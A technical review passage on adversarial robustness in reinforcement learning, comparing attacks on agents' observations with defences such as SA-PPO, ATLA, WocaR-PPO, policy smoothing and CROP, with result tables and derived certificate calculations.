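Smoothing the network cannot remove a weakness that lies in the policy itself. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with an agent that walks across a grid to a target while avoiding traps. The agent stores its best action for each cell in a table, so there is no network to exploit. An adversary that misreports the agent's position as a neighbouring cell can still make it walk into a trap repeatedly. A planning program computed a policy with memory for the same adversary, and that policy reached the target almost as reliably as it would without an attack.

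Their training method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), updates the adversary for a while against a fixed agent, then the agent against a fixed adversary, and repeats. They tested it with an ordinary network and with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which can use past observations. The table gives the lowest average reward under six kinds of attack, which did not yet include PA-AD.

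| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

According to the paper's text, ATLA without memory beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in its reported results SA-PPO does better on all four robots. With memory, ATLA beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d but does much worse on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers. Adding the divergence penalty gives the best result on every robot, though the gain on Walker2d is negligible. So for the larger robots, training against an adversary was no substitute for the penalty.

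Liang and colleagues later compared these methods with WocaR-PPO under a set of attacks that included PA-AD. PA-ATLA uses the same alternating scheme, with PA-AD as the training adversary, and RADIAL-PPO is the counterpart of RADIAL-DQN for robots. Each cell lists the reward without an attack, then the lowest average reward under any of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
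|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| ATLA with penalty | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
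| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

Training against one adversary gave limited protection against a later one. The ATLA agent on Ant kept a reward of 3,765 in the 2021 tests but 220 against PA-AD. WocaR-PPO, which never trains against an attacker, has the highest worst-case reward on every robot. Its lead over PA-ATLA exceeds the spread between episodes on every robot except Ant. PA-AD is not always the strongest attack, since the 2021 adversary lowered WocaR-PPO's reward more on Hopper.

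The comparison with SA-PPO may not isolate the effect of the worst-attack critic. The appendix describes WocaR-PPO's network as an LSTM, while SA-PPO uses a network without memory, and the 2021 experiments suggest that memory helps a robustly trained agent. Each method's results also come from a single agent, which Liang and colleagues chose from 30 for its middling performance.

On Atari, the ranking is similar but all the defences are weaker. When each pixel may change by up to three brightness levels, the PA-AD attack cuts SA-DQN's score on RoadRunner from 44,638 to 5,516 and WocaR-DQN's from 44,156 to 8,239. On BankHeist, it cuts their scores from more than 1,200 each to 489 and 754, respectively.

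### Policies that are both optimal and robust

In some tasks a policy can be smooth without losing performance, so the objection to uniform penalties does not always apply. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that the policy with the highest normal return is also the best policy under attack if the best action at the true state remains the best at every allowed false state, a condition it calls the "consistency assumption".

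Under this assumption the best policy has a divergence of zero, so a penalty on divergence doesn't require giving up normal reward, and any drop in that reward must come from the training method. SA-DQN's lower score on Freeway seems to have this cause, because SortRL certifies nearly every frame there without losing points.

The assumption can hold at every state when the states are distinct game screens, but not when they include a car's continuously varying position, unless one action is always best. The three-state example violates it completely, because the adversary can show any state in place of any other.

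The 2024 paper covers value-based agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Its successor, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extends the analysis to policy-based methods. When a robot's best torque changes smoothly with its posture, exact consistency fails almost everywhere, and some conflict between smoothness and performance remains.

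### Why the uniform penalty survives

Divergence penalties have remained part of robust training since 2022. WocaR-PPO includes one, as does the strongest version of ATLA. Luu and colleagues combined the 2020 penalty with rounding in 2024, and Pedley and colleagues combined it with pruning in 2025. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou studied such regularisation in 2026. The robot comparison above is from 2022, so it does not show which method is strongest now. Later researchers have added to the penalty more often than they have dropped it.

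One reason to choose SA-PPO over ATLA is that it needs less training. On Hopper, SA-PPO trained for 3.0 hours and 2 million steps, while ATLA took 5.6 hours and 5 million steps because its adversary needs its own experience. WocaR-PPO also took 2 million steps but only 2.3 hours, so this is not a reason to choose SA-PPO over WocaR-PPO.

A better reason for the uniform penalty is that it doesn't need an accurate critic. A weight based on action values protects a state only if the critic's estimates show the danger there, and critics are often wrong, as the weaker results of the robust Sarsa attack on Ant and Reacher suggest. If nothing is known about the action values, their range could be as large as the ceiling at every state, and the first-order term then gives no reason to weight one visited state more than another.

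The remainder is another reason for the uniform penalty, even when the critic is perfect. On the road with the soft shoulder, the action-value range is 0, so a penalty weighted by it lets τ grow freely. If τ rises to 0.5 on the road and stays at 0.01 on the shoulder, the loss at γ = 0.99 increases from 1.9 to about 50 (derived here), because the adversary can now push the car onto the shoulder at every other step and wait for the second mistake. Weighting by the range is safe only while τ is small everywhere, so a weighted penalty still needs some uniform penalty.

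## Policy smoothing and CROP: certificates on the return itself

Penalties on the divergence, weighted or uniform, made the simulated robots harder to attack but gave none of them a useful return certificate. Another group of methods bounds the return directly, without limiting how much the agent's actions change at each state. The engineer adds random noise to everything the agent observes, runs thousands of episodes, and calculates how far an adversary could lower the noisy agent's return.

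Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every observation before the policy receives it. Their adversary has a budget B for the whole episode, so the squared Euclidean lengths of its perturbations may add up to at most B². It can spread the perturbations evenly or concentrate them on the moments that matter most, such as when the ball reaches the paddle in Pong.

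Suppose the noisy agent's score reaches some threshold with probability at least p when there is no adversary. Under any adversary with budget B, it then reaches the threshold with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. A budget of B = σ lowers the guaranteed probability to Φ(1.33), or 91%, and a budget of 2.33σ lowers it to 50%. The formula contains neither the discount factor nor the largest reward, and it needs no analysis of the network.

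### One noisy draw per episode

The formula is easiest to derive for an episode with a single observation. The car receives a random reading centred on its true position, and the adversary moves the centre by B. Before the move, the readings that lead to a good outcome have total probability p. In the worst case, these are all the readings below some cut-off, and the adversary moves the centre up. The cut-off starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the centre, and the move reduces this distance by B/σ standard deviations. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, no other set of good readings with the same p gives a lower probability of a good outcome after the move.

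With many observations, the noise over the whole episode is one draw from a higher-dimensional Gaussian. If the adversary chooses all its perturbations in advance, they shift the Gaussian's centre by at most B, and the same argument applies.

An adversary can watch the car as it drives. If the noise in the first reading makes the car steer right, the adversary can infer something about that noise and use it to choose the next false reading. The second perturbation then depends on the first noise, so the readings no longer follow a Gaussian with a shifted centre, and the simple argument fails.

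Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds. They show that the adversary gains nothing by randomising, then work backwards from the end of the episode. For a given history, the most the adversary can do with its remaining budget depends only on the budget's size, not on direction or on how the adversary splits it between this step and the next, so they can merge the last two perturbations into one at the earlier step without changing the worst case. Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first observation, where the adversary has nothing to adapt to yet.

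They also construct a one-step game that attains the bound exactly, so no certificate that uses only p, B and σ can be better. In this game, the agent earns the reward only if one number in its noisy observation is below a cut-off.

### From probabilities to scores

The formula bounds the probability of reaching one score threshold, so a bound on the expected score combines the results for several thresholds. Suppose a noisy agent scores 0 in 10% of episodes, 20 in 50% and 30 in 40%, for an average of 22. It scores at least 20 with probability 0.9 and at least 30 with probability 0.4. With a budget of B = σ, the guaranteed probabilities fall to 0.61 and 0.11. The guaranteed average is then 20 × 0.61 + 10 × 0.11, or about 13 (derived here).

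The engineer has to estimate the probabilities from episodes, which limits what the method can certify. If the agent wins all of 10,000 test episodes, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it wins at least 99.97% of the time. The guaranteed chance of winning therefore falls to one half at B = 3.4σ, even for a perfect agent. A million episodes would raise this limit only to 4.5σ (derived here).

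Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each certificate, which takes about half an hour for their simplest task and nearly four hours for Freeway at their published running times. They tested four tasks, all without discounting:

| Task | Length | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balancing a pole on a cart | 200 steps | 4 numbers per frame | From a list |
| Pong, ending at the first goal | About 100 steps | 84 × 84 pixels | From a list |
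| Freeway | 250 steps | 84 × 84 pixels | From a list |
| Mountain Car, driving out of a valley | 999 steps | 2 numbers per frame | Continuous |

Kumar and colleagues plot the certified scores as curves against the attack budget B. On Pong and Cartpole, the noisy agent's certified score, which holds against every adversary within the budget, is higher than the score an ordinary agent kept under attack. They claim this only for these two tasks. Attacks on the noisy agents did far less damage than the certificates allow, and the paper leaves open whether the certificates are loose or the attacks were weak. An attacker can work out which action the agent prefers on average, but the agent acts on a single draw of noise that the attacker can't foresee.

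### A full game of Pong

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 goals. Kumar and colleagues explain that the bound assumes a worst case in which any perturbation affects all later rewards, whereas each round of Pong is almost independent of the one before. The bounds based on γ, Rmax and τ have the same weakness.

In an example derived here, a round lasts 100 steps, the noisy agent wins 99% of rounds, and the adversary can perturb each observation by 0.1σ. Over one round the total ℓ2 budget is σ, and the agent is guaranteed at least a 91% chance of winning. Over 20 rounds the budget is 4.5σ, and a certificate for the whole game would guarantee only about 15% of the points, even if the agent won every round of 10,000 sampled games. If the rounds are independent, certifying them one at a time still guarantees 91%.

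### CROP: three certificates

*CROP* limits the Euclidean length of each perturbation to ε, instead of limiting the total over all perturbations. It covers agents that choose from a list of actions by comparing scores, and it contains three methods.

The first certifies single actions, as SA-DQN does, but without analysing the network. At each step the agent adds many draws of noise to the observation and averages the resulting scores. Averaging makes the scores change slowly with the observation. If the scores lie between Vmin and Vmax, and q₁ and q₂ are the positions of the best and second-best averages within this range on a scale from 0 to 1, no perturbation shorter than

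(σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

changes the action. If q₁ is 0.6 and q₂ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.13σ. Allowing for the sampling error of 10,000 draws at 95% confidence reduces it to 0.10σ (derived here). More noise widens the radius through σ but also brings the two averages closer together, so the best σ depends on the game.

The second method smooths the whole episode, much as Kumar and colleagues do. A perturbation of length ε at each of T steps has a total length of ε√T, and the bounds depend on this total. One version bounds the average return and another bounds a percentile of the return. For example, if an episode has 200 steps, σ is 0.6 and ε is 0.03, then ε√T/σ is 0.71, and the median return under attack is at least the 24th percentile of the return without an attack.

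For the same case, the bound on the average return subtracts 56% of the range of possible returns. This is twice as much as necessary, because the proof uses the full width of that range where half is enough. Subtracting the midpoint from the return first, as with the action values earlier, reduces the 56% to 28% (derived here). *CROP* describes the average bound as loose and recommends the percentile bound.

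CROP's proof for the whole episode treats the perturbations as a fixed sequence, so it doesn't cover an adversary that reacts to the agent. The percentile formula still holds against such an adversary, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same result with B = ε√T.

### Searching the possible episodes

The third method in *CROP* uses the per-step radii to find the lowest return that any allowed perturbation could cause in a deterministic game. For each state, it computes the radius at which the second-best action becomes possible, then the third-best, and so on.

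Suppose the radii for the second-best action along an ordinary episode of three steps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. For ε below 0.01 no action can change, so the certified return is the ordinary return. At ε = 0.01 the action at the third step could change. The program takes the second-best action there, finishes the episode, computes the radii of any new states it reaches, and records the new return. It then raises ε to the next larger radius it has found and repeats the process. At each ε, the certified return is the lowest return among the episodes found so far.

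This search is the brute-force enumeration that Zhang and colleagues considered impractical, except that it uses the radii to skip branches. If rewards are never negative, it also drops a branch as soon as its score reaches the lowest return already found. In the worst case, the number of states to explore still grows exponentially with the number of values that describe a state.

The paper calls the result an absolute lower bound, but every radius is estimated from a random sample. If each radius holds with 95% confidence, up to 50 would be wrong on average in a search through 1,000 states, so a claim about the whole search needs much higher confidence at each state (derived here). The restriction to deterministic games also matters, because in such a game an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen. Kumar and colleagues made their Atari games random to prevent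 this.

### Certified and attacked returns

The *CROP* experiments applied these methods to nine kinds of trained agent on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a driving simulation called Highway. The certified returns never exceeded the agents' returns under PGD attacks, as valid lower bounds require. For the most robust agents on Freeway, the lower bound from the search equalled the return under attack over a wide range of ε. Where the two are equal, the attack is the worst possible and the bound cannot be raised.

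On Pong, the search certified a return above zero only for small σ and small ε, partly because most Pong agents tolerate less noise than Freeway agents. The suitable range of σ for most Pong agents was 0.01 to 0.03, while Freeway agents still played well with σ as high as 1.0. Agents trained on certified bounds did best in both games, RADIAL on Freeway and SA-DQN with convex relaxation on Pong. Some agents with equal scores under attack had very different certified scores.

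SA-DQN trained with PGD was also among the most certifiably robust agents on Freeway, although convex relaxation had certified none of its frames there in 2020. The two results are for different policies, one that averages its scores over noise and one that doesn't, so they don't prove that the earlier analysis was too loose.

### Square root or straight sum

Policy smoothing and the divergence route can start from the same facts. In the Cartpole example, with 200 steps, σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.03, suppose the noisy agent balances the pole for all 200 steps with probability 0.99. At each step the false reading shifts the centre of the noise by 0.05σ. By the Gaussian formula, this changes the distribution of noisy readings by a total-variation distance of 0.02, so the distribution of actions changes by at most 0.02.

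The divergence route adds up these distances, so 200 steps at 0.02 give a bound of 4, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The coupling argument keeps the bound below 1, but the probability that the attacked agent departs from the original at some point could still be as high as 98%. Subtracting that from 0.99 leaves a guarantee of about 1%.

Policy smoothing instead takes the square root of the sum of the squared perturbations. The total budget is therefore 0.03·√200 = 0.42, or 0.71σ, and the guaranteed probability of success is Φ(2.33 − 0.71), or 95%. The next table gives this report's own results from both calculations for other values of ε.

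| ε per step | Total budget ε√T | Per-step distances added up | Success guaranteed by coupling | Success guaranteed by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.085 | 0.8 | 44% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 0.42 | 4.0 | 1% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.85 | 8.0 | 0 | 82% |
| 0.12 | 1.70 | 15.9 | 0 | 31% |

Coupling guarantees a success rate of one half for ε below 0.005, and smoothing guarantees it for ε below 0.099, which is 20 times larger. This factor grows with the square root of the episode's length and is about 195 for 20,000 steps. The reason is the same as for the trajectory bound for SA-PPO, except that here the noise is in the observations rather than the actions.

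The square root explains most of the gain at ε = 0.03. A single total-variation distance for the whole episode would be 0.28, which would guarantee a success rate of 71%. The guarantee rises to 95% when the bound also uses the fact that the agent almost always succeeds without an attack, so few of the noisy episodes are close to failure.

### Where per-step certificates are stronger

The smoothing formula does not account for how the network responds to perturbations. For a policy that always takes the same action, Theorem 5 bounds the loss at zero, but the success rate guaranteed by smoothing still falls as B grows.

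The difference is large for SortRL on Freeway, where Nie and colleagues certify almost every action against a change of one brightness level in every pixel. On an 84 by 84 pixel screen, with brightness from 0 to 1, such a change has a Euclidean length of 84/255, or 0.33. Over 250 steps the total budget is 5.2. Even with noise of σ = 1, as wide as the whole brightness range, and success in all 10,000 sampled episodes, the chance of success guaranteed by the smoothing formula is below 4% (derived here). Per-step certificates are better suited to attacks that change every pixel slightly, because they assume a limit on the change to each pixel.

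Policy smoothing is well suited to certifying against attacks that change a few frames a lot. In the Cartpole example, an adversary with a total budget of 0.42 may use it all on one observation, changing it by 14 times the per-step limit of 0.03. The smoothing certificate covers this attack, but a per-step certificate for ε = 0.03 does not.

### Return certificates since 2025

Training with noise lets an agent cope with noise later, but it doesn't directly enlarge the budget that the formula can certify. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) reports that the certified return of agents trained this way soon drops to zero as the budget grows. The paper's training method, CAMP, aims to raise the certificate directly. An engineer normally finds the certified budget by testing one value of B after another, and CAMP replaces this search with a formula that training can optimise.

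Let r be the lowest return among the sampled episodes and P a lower limit on the probability of reaching it. The expected return stays at or above a target ξ for any total budget up to σ·[Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r)]. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the sampling inequality that CAMP uses gives P = 0.986. If the lowest sampled return is 20 and the target is 10, the certified budget is 2.2σ. If even one sampled episode has a return of 0, the formula certifies nothing (derived here), so it can guide training but not replace the full calculation.

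CAMP trains the agent to enlarge a similar radius at each step. An ordinary DQN learns the game, and a second network learns to copy its actions while increasing its own certified radius. Using separate networks keeps the radius objective from disturbing the DQN's estimates of the return. CAMP achieved up to twice the certified expected return of the baselines, but it applies only to agents that choose from a list of actions.

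Li and colleagues (2026) certify the exponential utility of the return X, defined as (1/β)·ln E[exp(βX)]. A negative β expresses aversion to risk, so the utility penalises bad episodes more than an average does. An agent that scores 200 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest has an average return of 190, but its utility at β = −0.01 is 172 (derived here). An operator who cares about occasional very low returns could prefer a guarantee on the utility.

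Their method extends ReCePS, a framework by Mu and colleagues (2024), and considers every distribution of noisy episodes within a certain divergence of the distribution without an adversary. This set includes every distribution the adversary can cause, as well as others, so the lowest utility in it is a valid lower bound. Finding this minimum is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve reliably.

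Li and colleagues compared agents trained with different values of β on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets, but too much aversion lowered them again because the policies became overcautious. This pattern held even for certificates on the ordinary average return. They describe their work as the first to improve certificates rather than only compute them, although CAMP had the same aim in January 2025.

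None of these certificates uses the policy's divergence at each state. Li and colleagues instead bound the divergence between two distributions of whole noisy episodes, and the bound depends only on the adversary's budget and the noise. In the Cartpole example, the KL divergence between these distributions is at most 0.25, whatever the network does with the readings (derived here). CAMP's per-step radius measures how far an observation can move before the action changes, not how much the action probabilities change.

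### Requirements and budgets

Each method trades the analysis of the network for some other requirement.

| Method | Noise while the agent runs | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | One draw per step | Thousands of episodes; any kind of action |
| CROP, whole episode | One draw per step | Thousands of episodes |
| CROP, search | Many draws per step | A list of actions and a deterministic game that a program can replay |
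| Per-step certificates (SA-DQN, SortRL) | None | A list of actions and a network that a program can analyse |
| Theorem 5 | Only in the actions, if they are continuous | A limit on τ in every state, γ and Rmax |

An agent that sees noisy observations usually earns a lower return. The certificate holds only for the noisy agent, and only in the environment where it played the sampled episodes. If the engineer samples in a simulator and the real road is more slippery, the certified return may not hold on the road. Theorem 5 still applies on the road if the limit on τ covers all the states that can occur there.

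The same numerical limit allows a larger total perturbation when it applies to each step instead of the whole episode, and a still larger one when it applies to each pixel. Suppose the limit is 1/255, about 0.004, and the episode has 250 Freeway screens. Policy smoothing and CAMP limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation over the whole episode, so the total is at most 0.004. *CROP* limits the Euclidean size at each step, which allows a total of 0.062. The SA-DQN experiments limit the change to each pixel, which allows a total of 5.2, or 1,300 times the first figure (derived here).

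Another difference is that, for agents that see several recent frames at once, Kumar and colleagues let the adversary alter each frame only when it first appears. The altered frame then stays in the agent's memory. An adversary that could alter all four frames in a four-frame memory afresh at every step would have twice the total budget under the same per-frame limit.
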